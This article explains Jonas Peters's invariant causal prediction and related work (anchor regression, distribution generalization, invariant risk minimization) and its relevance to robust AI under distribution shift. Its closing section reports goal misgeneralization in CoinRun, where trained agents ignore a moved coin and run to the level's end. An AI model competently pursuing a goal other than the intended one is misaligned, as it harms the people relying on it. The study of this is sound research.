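# What Jonas Peters's causal invariance work implies for robust and safe AI

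## Finding direct causes by comparing environments: the gene knock-out case

Invariant causal prediction is a statistical method for finding the causes of an outcome by comparing data from different conditions. It relies on an idea that economists and statisticians have discussed since the 1940s, that the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes tends to stay the same when something else in the system changes. Other correlations with the outcome may vanish or reverse. This matters for AI because a machine-learning system usually learns any correlation that helps it predict its training data, causal or not, and some of those correlations fail once the system is in use.

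Jonas Peters, a statistician at ETH Zurich, developed the method with Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen. Die Junge Akademie's profile *Jonas Peters* lists his research areas as causality, statistics and machine learning. He was previously professor of statistics in Copenhagen, a post he began in July 2019 according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jonas Peters, Professor of Statistics*.

As far as his talks and interviews show, Peters has made no public statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk. He comes closest in a short essay in *Causality* (Peters, 2018), which considers a driverless car that has learned to recognise pedestrians from labelled examples. A few years after the car leaves the factory, more people start wearing green jackets, and the car still has to recognise them. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it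 is used on. Peters adds that high-risk situations usually look very different from most of the training data. He writes that causal ideas "may give us a hint" about which parts of a model to trust after a shift, but in 2018 he described the connection as mainly unexplored.

### Structural causal models and predictors that break

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. The direct causes of an outcome, also called its parents, are the variables that appear in the outcome's equation. An intervention changes the equations of one or more variables and leaves the others unchanged. Deleting a gene, for example, replaces the equation for its activity with the constant zero.

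Peters illustrates this with two genes, A and B, whose activity correlates equally well with some physical trait. Gene A causes the trait. If a biologist deletes it, the trait should fall, and the regression line from the original data still predicts the new value. Gene B has no effect on the trait, but the two correlate because a third gene, C, influences both. Such a common cause is called a confounder. Deleting B leaves the trait in its usual range, so the regression line for B mispredicts its value.

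The correlation between B and the trait is spurious in the sense that matters here: it helps prediction under the original conditions but can vanish or reverse when conditions change. Confounders are one origin of spurious correlations. Effects of the outcome are another, and a small example is enough to show how they mislead a predictor. Suppose X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

Y = X1 + noise of variance 1

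X2 = Y + noise of variance s

The noise terms are independent, all averages are zero, and the task is to predict Y from X1 and X2. Let s be 0.25. Then X2 is a fairly close copy of Y, and the best predictor is 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2. Its error is 0.2 times the noise in Y minus 0.8 times the noise in X2, so its mean squared error is 0.04·1 + 0.64·0.25 = 0.2. A predictor that uses X1 alone cannot account for any of the noise in Y, so its mean squared error is 1, five times as large on these data.

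Suppose s rises to 9, as it might if X2 were a reading from a sensor that had gone bad. The predictor 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2 then has an error of 0.04·1 + 0.64·9 = 5.8. The predictor that uses only X1 still has an error of 1, because the equation for Y has not changed. Predicting from the direct cause alone is less accurate while the shift is small, but the error does not depend on what happens to X2.

### Testing every subset

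In this example it is obvious which input to trust because we know the equations, but in practice they are unknown. Researchers already knew that causal models have an invariance property. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed to reverse the reasoning and use invariance to discover the causes. Their journal version, *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016), appeared with comments from other statisticians, several of which bear on how far one can rely on the method.

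The raw material is data from several environments. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or an experiment, whose data have their own distribution. Nobody needs to know which variables differ between environments, or why. A set of input variables is an invariant set if the outcome has the same conditional distribution given those variables in every environment. For linear models this means that a regression of Y on the set has the same coefficients everywhere and leaves errors with the same distribution everywhere. The algorithm then has two steps:

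1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that it is an invariant set, at a chosen significance level α such as 5 percent.
2. Return the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

The second step is needed because more than one subset may pass, and we can't tell from the data which one is the set of direct causes. We can safely call a variable a direct cause only if it is in every subset that passes.

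We can compare two environments for the example above. In environment 1, the variance of X1 is 1 and s is 0.25. In environment 2, the variance of X1 is 4 and s is 1. With unlimited data, the four regressions give the following results.

| Inputs | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | error 2 | error 5 | no |
| X1 | 1·X1, error 1 | 1·X1, error 1 | yes |
| X2 | 0.89·X2, error 0.22 | 0.83·X2, error 0.83 | no |
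| X1 and X2 | 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2, error 0.2 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, error 0.5 | no |

Only {X1} remains, so the method returns X1. Of the three predictors that use any input, the one that uses only X1 is the least accurate in environment 1, so a procedure that ranks predictors by accuracy there would not have picked it.

Suppose instead that the variance of X1 is 1 in both environments and only s differs. Then Y has variance 2 in both, so the empty set passes, as does {X1}. These two sets have no variable in common, so the method returns nothing. X1 is a cause of Y, but we cannot establish that from these data, because the same distributions would arise if Y caused X1 and X1 were half of Y plus noise of variance 0.5.

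If s stays at 0.25 and only the variance of X1 changes, {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass, and they share only X1. (Peters's later work calls invariant sets like {X1, X2}, which keep reliable effects of the outcome, stable blankets.) So a change upstream of the outcome was enough to identify its cause, while a change downstream only ruled out X2. Peters and colleagues prove more general versions of this for linear Gaussian models. The full set of direct causes is identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely, if every input has its own intervention that actually shifts it. In some systems, a single intervention on the direct cause downstream of all the others is enough, barring coincidences in the coefficients.

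With finite samples, two regressions never agree exactly, so step 1 needs a statistical test. The faster of the two tests in the paper fits one regression to the data from all environments, then checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

### The guarantee and what it requires

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable the method returns is a direct cause of Y. The true set of direct causes, S*, is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the sets that the second step intersects, so the output can contain only members of S*.

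This argument depends only on the test of S*, so mistakes about the other subsets don't invalidate it. Wrongly accepting a subset can only make the output smaller. The method therefore needs no correction for the huge number of tests it performs.

The guarantee limits only how often the method names a false cause. The method may miss true causes, and an empty answer always satisfies the guarantee. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of random linear system, with 1,000 data sets each. With the limit set at 5 percent, their method stayed within it in every system, while each rival method named a false cause at least 40 percent of the time in some systems. Their method was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 systems, while LiNGAM, a rival that exploits noise that isn't normally distributed, was the best in 54.

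The argument needs S* to be invariant, and two things can prevent that. The first is an intervention on Y itself. If the noise in Y had variance 3 in environment 2, the error when predicting Y from X1 alone would rise from 1 to 3, all four subsets would fail the invariance test, and the method would return nothing. Returning nothing is a fairly benign failure, but it can still be a serious loss. Niels Richard Hansen, a statistician at Copenhagen, objected in the discussion of Peters and colleagues' paper that a single environment without invariance is enough to undo the result, even when some model comes close to being invariant. Peters and colleagues describe a variant that tolerates interventions on Y in a limited number of environments.

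The other is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of Y and one of its direct causes. The basic version of the method assumes there is none. If there is one, the method may still return nothing, or it may return an indirect cause in place of a direct one. Peters and colleagues show that with unlimited data it will not return an effect of Y, provided they also assume faithfulness, which means that no influences cancel exactly. Joris Mooij of the University of Amsterdam thought the basic guarantee had a potentially huge advantage because it doesn't require faithfulness. He also pointed out that assuming no hidden confounders is a strong assumption, and one likely to fail in practice.

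The method also needs more than one environment. With only one, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set always passes and the answer is always empty. Each added environment makes invariance harder to satisfy, so fewer subsets pass and the set of identifiable causes can only grow, as long as the direct causes remain invariant there too.

Researchers who have only one data set can sometimes split it into environments, but they must not split on Y, on an effect of Y or on any direct cause of Y that is missing from the inputs. The last condition is easy to get wrong. To find causes of obtaining a degree, Peters and colleagues divided the records of 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. The method selected test scores and whether the father had a degree. Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton, economists at Cambridge, replied that labour economists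 have long used distance to college because they think it affects attendance, which contradicts the assumption behind the split.

Philip Dawid, also at Cambridge, raised a more basic objection. He described a system in which two different sets of inputs are invariant across both observed environments, but only one is sure to stay invariant after a new kind of intervention. The observed data are not enough to determine which one. In general, he argued, we have no reason to expect an invariance found in the observed environments to persist in an entirely new one without strong additional assumptions. Dawid was writing about statistics, but his argument also applies to AI. Deployment is often a new environment, so invariance across all the training environments is not enough reason to trust a predictor there. Intersecting the surviving sets protects against naming a false cause, but it does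 not ensure that a predictor based on any one of those sets is safe everywhere.

### The cost of the search

With p inputs, there are 2^p subsets to test. The pupil data had 13 inputs, so there were 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 passed. Thirty inputs would give more than a billion. If the empty set passes, the search can stop, because the answer is then empty. Otherwise, one can save time by testing only small subsets, or by first using an ordinary regression method to reduce the inputs to a short list, which requires assuming that the list contains the direct causes.

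A fast general method may not exist. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that merely deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with only two environments and linear relationships. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, though the result does not show that the time must grow exponentially. Gu and colleagues also offer a method that needs less computation and works under additional conditions on the variables. In simulations with four to nine inputs, *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) compares the full search with a simpler greedy search that never reconsiders a step it has rejected, and finds the greedy search more prone to error as the number of inputs grows.

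### The yeast experiment

Gene knock-out data suit the method unusually well because biologists can delete a gene and see whether a predicted effect occurs. They also show why correlation is a poor guide to causation. In *A stability upgrade for data-driven models*, Peters (2019) presented the most strongly correlated predictor in a large set of yeast measurements, then showed that an intervention on it revealed it was not a cause.

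The data measure the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from knock-out strains, each of which lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the pooled knock-out samples as the other. To keep the answers out of the training data, they divided the deleted genes into three groups. When they tested whether one gene was a cause of another's activity, they used only the two groups that did not contain the first gene. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, since deleting it would have been an intervention on Y.

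For example, the activity of a gene called YMR321C varies much more in the knock-out strains than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set fails the test. No significant difference remains between the two environments once the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, is taken into account, so the set containing only YPL273W passes. Neither gene is among those deleted in this comparison.

Searching all subsets of 6,170 genes was infeasible, so the researchers used regression to select ten candidate causes for each target and tested the 176 subsets containing at most three of them. They expected some of the method's assumptions to fail, particularly linearity and the absence of hidden variables, so they discarded any target for which no subset fitted reasonably well. They also kept only results in which the method identified a single cause.

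Eight predicted effects remained that could be checked against the data. A prediction counted as correct if, in the strain without the supposed cause, the target's activity was in the lowest or highest 1 percent of its range in ordinary yeast. Six of the eight were correct. A random guess is correct 9.2 percent of the time, so eight guesses would average fewer than one correct prediction, and more than four would be correct less than once in a thousand attempts. For each of four rival approaches, one or two of the eight top-ranked predictions were correct.

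Eight predictions, six of them correct, are a small sample, and the result depends somewhat on the settings. A different regression method for choosing the candidates gave five correct out of eight. When Peters and colleagues relaxed the requirement that some subset fit well, the method made 21 predictions and nine were correct. That rate is much lower but still far above chance.

The method also found very few effects. The knock-out strains allowed checks of about nine million pairs of genes, and if 9.2 percent of those count as effects, the method found six out of several hundred thousand. Some of those it missed are indirect effects, which the method is not designed to find, and others were missed because of the strict significance threshold. Still, on real data, a method with this guarantee was usually right when it named a cause but very seldom named one, even with 1,479 interventions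 to learn from.

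## When relying only on causes pays: proofs and tests

Predicting from direct causes alone trades accuracy on the training data for an error that stays the same when other variables change. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how large the changes are. Statisticians compare predictors by worst-case risk, the largest expected error over a stated class of distributions, such as all those a given set of interventions can produce. A predictor is worst-case optimal for a class if no other has a smaller worst-case risk over it.

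In the earlier example, X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and the noise in X2 has variance s, which is 0.25 in training. The predictor that uses both variables, 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2, has an error of 0.04 + 0.64·s, while X1 alone has an error of 1. X1 alone is therefore better only when s exceeds 1.5, six times its training value.

Suppose an engineer knows that s may rise but will never exceed 9. A predictor of the form (1 − b)·X1 + b·X2 has a risk of (1 − b)² + b²·s, which is largest at s = 9. The best choice is b = 0.1, with a worst-case risk of 0.9. Using X1 alone gives a slightly higher risk of 1, so it is not worst-case optimal here. For any limit S on the noise, the best weight on X2 is 1/(1 + S) and the worst-case risk is S/(1 + S), which stays below 1 but approaches it as S grows.

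| Predictor | s = 0.25 | s = 1.5 | s = 9 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5.80 | 64.04 |
| 0.9·X1 + 0.1·X2 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| X1 alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compromise in the middle row has four times the error of the all-variable predictor under training conditions. It also depends on the engineer being right about the limit. Once s passes 19, it does worse than X1 alone, and at s = 100 its error is 1.81.

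### Anchor regression: protection up to a chosen strength

We could work out that compromise because we knew the equations. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters, 2019) proposes a way to find one from data. The method needs an extra variable, the anchor, which marks a source of variation in the training data, such as a hospital label or an experimental batch. Nothing else in the system may influence the anchor, and it need not be available when the predictor is in use.

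Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that make the mean squared residual as small as possible, where the residual is the outcome minus the prediction. Anchor regression splits the residual into a part that is linearly predictable from the anchor and a remainder, and minimises

(mean square of the remainder) + γ · (mean square of the anchor-predictable part)

If the anchor is a hospital label, the second term measures how much the average error differs between hospitals. At γ = 1 the two terms sum to the mean squared residual, so the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises differences between hospitals more. As γ grows without limit, the method becomes instrumental variables regression, a technique from econometrics that recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through the inputs.

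The main theorem relates γ to the strength of shift interventions, which add some amount to a variable and let the change spread through the system. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any coefficients, the quantity above equals the largest mean squared error over a class of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, and are up to √γ times as strong. Minimising the quantity therefore minimises the worst-case mean squared error over those shifts.

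One of their examples shows why. The anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden confounder, and H and both noise terms have variance 1:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2·H + noise

The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.67 because X is also correlated with H, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. In new data, a shift of size t replaces A. With a coefficient b, the residual contains the term (1 − b)·t, so the shift adds (1 − b)²·t² to the error. In training, t is always 1 or −1, so the part of the residual that the anchor predicts has a mean square of (1 − b)². Multiplying this by γ gives exactly the error that a shift of size √γ would add.

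| Coefficient of X | t = 1, as in training | t = 2.24 (√5) | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (least squares) | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 1.29 (anchor regression, γ = 5) | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| 1 (causal) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient begins to outperform least squares at t = 2 and anchor regression at about t = 3.5. Someone who expects moderate shifts should therefore prefer anchor regression, but they have to choose γ, and they can't tell from the training data how strong future shifts will be.

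The direction of a shift matters as well as its strength. In another example from the same paper, the shift acts on the hidden confounder instead of on X. The true causal coefficient then predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. Using causes alone protects against changes to the inputs, but not against changes to unmeasured variables that also affect the outcome.

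### When the causal predictor is worst-case optimal

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, with Peters as last author, asked in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2021) which classes of interventions make the causal predictor the best choice. In their setting, the outcome is Y = f(X) + noise. The causal function f may be nonlinear, and hidden variables may influence both X and the noise. Interventions may change X but must leave the equation for Y unchanged. The framework also covers inputs that are effects of Y, such as X2, by treating the noise in Y as a hidden variable that influences them.

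For any predictor g, the expected squared error under an intervention has three parts:

mean of (f − g)² + variance of the noise + 2 · mean of noise · (f − g)

If g = f, only the noise variance remains, and it is the same under every intervention. Another predictor can do better only if the last part is negative enough to outweigh the first, so g must correlate with the noise in Y. In the running example, X2 makes this possible because it is a noisy copy of Y.

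Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes the inputs independent of the hidden variables. The last part is then zero, so no predictor can beat f under such an intervention. Since f has the same error under all the others, a single confounding-removing intervention in the class is enough to make f worst-case optimal. For example, suppose X2 is a sensor that someone may unplug, in which case it reads zero whatever the value of Y. If X1 has variance 1, the compromise 0.9·X1 + 0.1·X2 then has an error of 1.01, compared with 1 for X1 alone. So even if s never exceeds 9, X1 alone is the safer predictor by the worst-case standard if the sensor might be unplugged.

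A second result covers linear predictors when interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction. If a predictor's worst-case risk is no larger than that of f, its mean squared difference from f is at most four times the noise variance under every intervention. But interventions this strong can make the mean squared difference between any two different linear functions arbitrarily large, so f alone minimizes worst-case risk among linear predictors. In the running example, only X2 becomes more variable, so this result does not apply. Using X1 alone is still worst-case optimal if s has no limit, because any nonzero weight on X2 then makes the error unlimited.

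A non-causal predictor may be better if the class of interventions is narrower, but the advantage depends on specifying that class correctly. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor that is worst-case optimal for one class never has a larger worst-case risk than f if the actual interventions belong to that class. If they fall outside it, the predictor can do worse than f, and the paper's counterexample works the same way as the jump from s = 9 to s = 100. The paper is about regression and does not discuss AI safety. Still, this seems the best argument for causal predictors in safety-critical systems, because designers often cannot list in advance the changes such a system will meet.

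### When no method can generalize

Even a designer who knows the class of interventions may be unable to find the right predictor, because two models can produce identical training data but require different predictors after an intervention. Christiansen and colleagues prove three impossibility results of this kind.

In the first, a hidden variable H has an unknown scale σ, so that H = σ·e, where e is noise of variance 1. H influences both X and Y, but only through the ratio H/σ:

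X = H/σ + other terms

Y = β·X + H/σ + noise

Because H/σ equals e, σ cancels out of the training data and cannot be estimated from any amount of it. Suppose an intervention now sets X equal to H. Then H/σ equals X/σ, and the best slope for predicting Y from X is β + 1/σ, which the training data cannot determine. The causal slope β is not optimal for any value of σ. With noise of variance 1, its error is 2, while the best slope has an error of 1. However, β is the only slope whose error stays bounded over all values of σ.

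This intervention is so harmful because it lets the hidden variable influence X in a new way. Christiansen and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the class of interventions so that either every intervention leaves the hidden variables' influence on X in its original form, or at least one removes the confounding.

The second impossibility result concerns inputs outside the training support, the range of input values that can occur in the training distribution. Suppose we know the causal function perfectly on that range, but elsewhere we know only that it is continuous. For any predictor, there is a continuous function that matches the true one on the training support and differs from the predictor by any amount we choose, such as a million, somewhere outside it. The training data would look the same if that function were the true one, so no method can rule it out or guarantee a limit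 on the error for new inputs.

Generalization therefore requires the extrapolation assumption that any two functions under consideration that agree on the training support agree everywhere. Straight lines meet this condition, and so do smooth functions that continue as straight lines outside the support. Generalization is possible even to distributions very far from the training data if this assumption holds, the training data determine the causal function f on the support, and the class of interventions meets the restriction above. The proof is short because, under the assumption, knowing f on the support is enough to know it everywhere.

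A weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the slope of the function f never exceeds K, no new input lies further than δ from the training support, and the class of interventions includes one that removes confounding. Then a predictor that matches f on the support has a worst-case risk at most 4δ²K² + 4δK·(standard deviation of the noise) above the best possible. With noise of variance 1, this bound is 0.44 when δK is 0.1 and 8 when δK is 1, so the guarantee is useful only near the training data.

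A third impossibility result concerns interventions that affect X indirectly, by setting an external variable, such as an anchor, to a value not seen in training. If its effect on X could be any continuous function, the training data do not determine how far X will move. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, with hidden confounding, the causal predictor is then not worst-case optimal, but every other linear predictor could have an arbitrarily large error. This holds even if Y is known to depend linearly on X.

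Christiansen and colleagues also built an estimator, NILE, that assumes the causal function continues as a straight line outside the support. In simulations with 200 data points, it predicted better there than a flexible method without that assumption, and slightly worse inside the support. The simulated functions did continue as straight lines, so the experiment shows how much the assumption helps when it is true.

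The result on extrapolation matters for neural networks, although the paper does not make this connection. Large networks can fit almost any continuous function, so good performance on the training data places no limit on their errors far from that data, whether or not they have learned the right causes. Any limit has to come from further assumptions or from training data that cover a wider range, known as the support. Christiansen and colleagues regard data augmentation, the practice of adding rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of training images, as a way to enlarge the support.

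### Tests on real data, and whether the shifts were too mild

The proofs show what happens under given interventions, but not how often real changes are large enough for causal predictors to outperform other predictors. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested this broadly in their 2024 paper *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They assembled 16 prediction tasks from tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task they selected the inputs that plausibly cause the outcome, trained some models on those inputs and others on all inputs, and compared them in the training domains and in new ones.

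The models that used all inputs were more accurate than the causal models in every task, in both old and new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. Causal methods designed to generalize across domains did no better than standard models trained on the selected causes.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why methods based on invariance often do worse in such comparisons. The training environments are usually too few or too similar to identify the invariant inputs. Even if the invariant inputs are identifiable, they may not predict the outcome well.

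Defenders of causal methods can reply that the shifts in these benchmarks are too mild for invariance to help. A simulated example from Kostin and colleagues partly supports this. It has two causes and two effects of the outcome, and three of these four inputs shift by t, measured in standard deviations of the noise in each variable. In the new domain, a linear model trained on all four inputs has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, while a model trained on the two causes has an error of 1. The all-input model is better until t reaches about 2.4, and many real populations probably differ by less than that.

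Kostin and colleagues also found some evidence for relying only on causes in an experiment with a stronger shift. They used measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarizers and sensors, and their target was an intervention that changes the distribution a great deal. The ordinary model trained on the source data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then by a model that used only the causes returned by invariant causal prediction. We would expect this order under a large shift. But the experiment covers a single target in a device whose causal structure is well understood, which is about as favourable a setting as causal methods are likely to get.

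The reply does not account for everything Nastl and Hardt found. If the selected inputs were an invariant set, we would expect the causal models to lose less accuracy than the others between domains, even under mild shifts, but they did not. The most likely explanation is that some causes were missing, or that the relationship between causes and outcome differed between domains. In either case, a larger shift would not necessarily have helped the causal models. This is not conclusive, because an invariant classifier can also lose accuracy when a new domain contains more borderline cases. The reply would be more convincing if its defenders measured the size of the shift beforehand and predicted which model would perform better.

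Safety depends on more than average performance under everyday shifts. Peters remarks that high-risk situations tend to look very different from the training data, which suggests that rare, large shifts matter most. Causal predictors should do best under these shifts, but they are also the shifts most likely to take inputs outside the training support, where even a causal predictor depends on an extrapolation assumption.

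### What a few labelled examples can settle

In practice, developers can often collect a few labelled examples from the new domain. Kostin and colleagues worked out how much causal knowledge helps in that situation for linear regression. Even incomplete causal knowledge gives the developer a list of input sets that may be invariant. The developer trains one model per set on the plentiful source data, then uses the examples from the new domain to choose among the models.

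Their procedure uses half of the target examples to fit a fresh model and discards every candidate that is too far from it. This protects against ending up with something worse than training on the target data alone. With the other half it forms a weighted average of the remaining candidates, discards those that are far from the average, and repeats. If source data are abundant and one candidate is very good, the procedure matches that candidate as long as the others are worse by more than about

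log(number of candidates) / (number of target examples)

Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples may need a gap of about the square root of this. If two candidates' risks differ by 0.01, separating them this way may take roughly ten thousand examples instead of a hundred, ignoring constants.

Kostin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for two candidates, which holds even with unlimited source data. If the number of target examples is below some constant divided by the difference in risk, any rule for picking a candidate has, in some situations, a fixed chance of picking the worse one. Any method, including one that combines the candidates, then has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least an eighth of the difference. This lower bound matches the upper bound for two candidates. It is not yet known whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists.

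Large shifts make the choice easier because they raise the risk of the non-invariant candidates, which widens the gap. In the simulation, four target examples were too few to rule out the bad candidates under medium-sized shifts, and eight worked much better. Under large shifts, even choosing from all possible subsets produced a good predictor.

The same example shows that a correct causal finding can still produce a bad predictor. If the two source environments differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction returns only that cause. When the second cause shifts by t in the new domain, a model based on the first alone has an error of 2 + t². Keeping every set that passed the invariance test is safer, because the set of both causes is among them, and a few target examples can then help identify it.

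Kostin and colleagues also tried gene activity data from human cells, with one gene as the outcome and nine as inputs. The invariance test rejected every subset of the inputs, probably because many unmeasured genes influence the measured ones and perhaps because the relationships are not linear. They had to use all 512 subsets as candidates, so the experiment tested their selection procedure without any help from causal knowledge.

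## Neural networks that learn a shortcut or the wrong goal: the coin case

Every method so far starts from a list of meaningful variables, such as gene activity or a father's education, and selects among them. But an image is a list of pixels. No single pixel makes something a cow, so we can't call any subset of pixels the direct causes of the label. The causes are things in the scene, such as the animal's shape, and a neural network has to construct variables for them from the pixels. It can construct a variable for the background just as easily. Text raises the same problem.

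### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to look for invariance inside a neural network. Its example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most cows in the training photos stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Researchers call a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation a shortcut. Suppose the photos come from two countries, with 80 percent of cows in pastures in one and 90 percent in the other. Developers usually shuffle such data together, which hides the difference. If they keep the two countries' photos separate, they can see that the link between pastures and cows varies.

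Invariant risk minimization (IRM) treats the network as a representation, which turns an image into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into an answer. It looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, and among those it prefers the one with the lowest total error. This is hard to solve exactly, so in practice the network minimises the sum over environments of

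error + λ · (slope of the error as the output is rescaled)²

The slope is how fast the error changes as w, a number that multiplies the network's output, moves away from 1. If rescaling the output would reduce the error in some environment, the classifier is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The network has to classify each digit as below 5 or not, but they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape alone gives at most 75 percent accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and only 10 percent in the test.

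| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, produced a network that relied mostly on colour. Compared with that network, the one trained with IRM was about 17 points less accurate in training and about 50 points more accurate in the test, where it scored six points below a network that never saw the colours.

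### Why invariance in training may not last

IRM can select a shortcut even with unlimited data if there are too few environments. In the running example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. In environment 1, X1 has variance 1 and the noise in X2 has variance 0.25. In environment 2, both variances are twice as large. The predictor X1 has an error of 1 in each environment and a penalty of zero. The predictor X2 − 0.5·X1 also has a penalty of zero, but its errors are only 0.5 and 1, so IRM with a large λ selects it. If the variance of the noise in X2 rises to 9 while X1 has variance 1, this predictor's error is 9.25, compared with 4.8 for an ordinary regression on the pooled data.

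Peters's original method would return X1 here, because no other subset of the inputs has the same regression in both environments. IRM can also combine inputs into new features, so it needs more environments to rule out the bad combinations. The theorem in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper requires at least three environments for a single feature built from two inputs.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold in a related model of classification. Some features have the same relationship with the label everywhere, while others, which they call environmental, have a relationship that varies. If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Each environment adds one equation that a combination of environmental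 features must satisfy to look invariant. With at least as many features as equations, a solution exists, and adding it to the invariant features lowers the training error. An image background might easily have hundreds of features, and few datasets have hundreds of environments. (The example with X1 and X2 falls outside this model because the variance of the cause changes.)

For nonlinear networks, having many training environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained network everywhere else. Almost all the training data lie where the predictor uses the invariant features, so its IRM penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. On test data far enough from every training environment, it behaves like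 an ordinarily trained network on nearly all inputs. If the environmental correlations have also reversed, it can be wrong almost every time.

The proof shows that this predictor scores almost the same as a good one under the IRM objective, but not that training will find it. The problem concerns inputs outside the training support, as do the impossibility results on extrapolation. The coloured digits couldn't have exposed it, because the test images have the same two colours as the training images. Even on the digits, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM could fail, most clearly in a variant where colour, rather than the digit, had the stable relationship with the label.

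IRM is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that IRM does poorly on real images in DomainBed, a standard collection of image tests with several domains. The paper's own method beat ordinary training by 88.4 to 86.7 percent on one dataset and by 82.0 to 77.6 percent on another, but the researchers chose its settings with validation data from the test domain. *ODP-Bench* (2025) concludes that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training, and small gains that depend on test-domain data do little to contradict that.

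Results are better when the environments differ a lot or the developer has some data from the new one. In simulations in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), more diverse environments helped both IRM and ordinary training, and on the worst-off group they helped IRM more than ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used a small number of unlabelled target images and prepared for a range of distributions they might have come from. Its accuracy gain over ordinary training was 38.9 percent on photos of birds with misleading backgrounds, but only 6.6 percent on coloured digits. Cheng et al. (2026) point out in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that researchers designed IRM and its relatives mainly for classification and had not adapted them to fine-tuning models that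 generate language.

### The coin at the end of the level

A shortcut makes a classifier give wrong answers, but it may lead an agent to competently do something nobody wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for what it does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

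Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

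They also replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through, and the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. These values did not change significantly when a coin was visible. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to go right.

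Such an agent may run into the coin on its way, which makes it easy to overestimate how often it seeks the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference could simply reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

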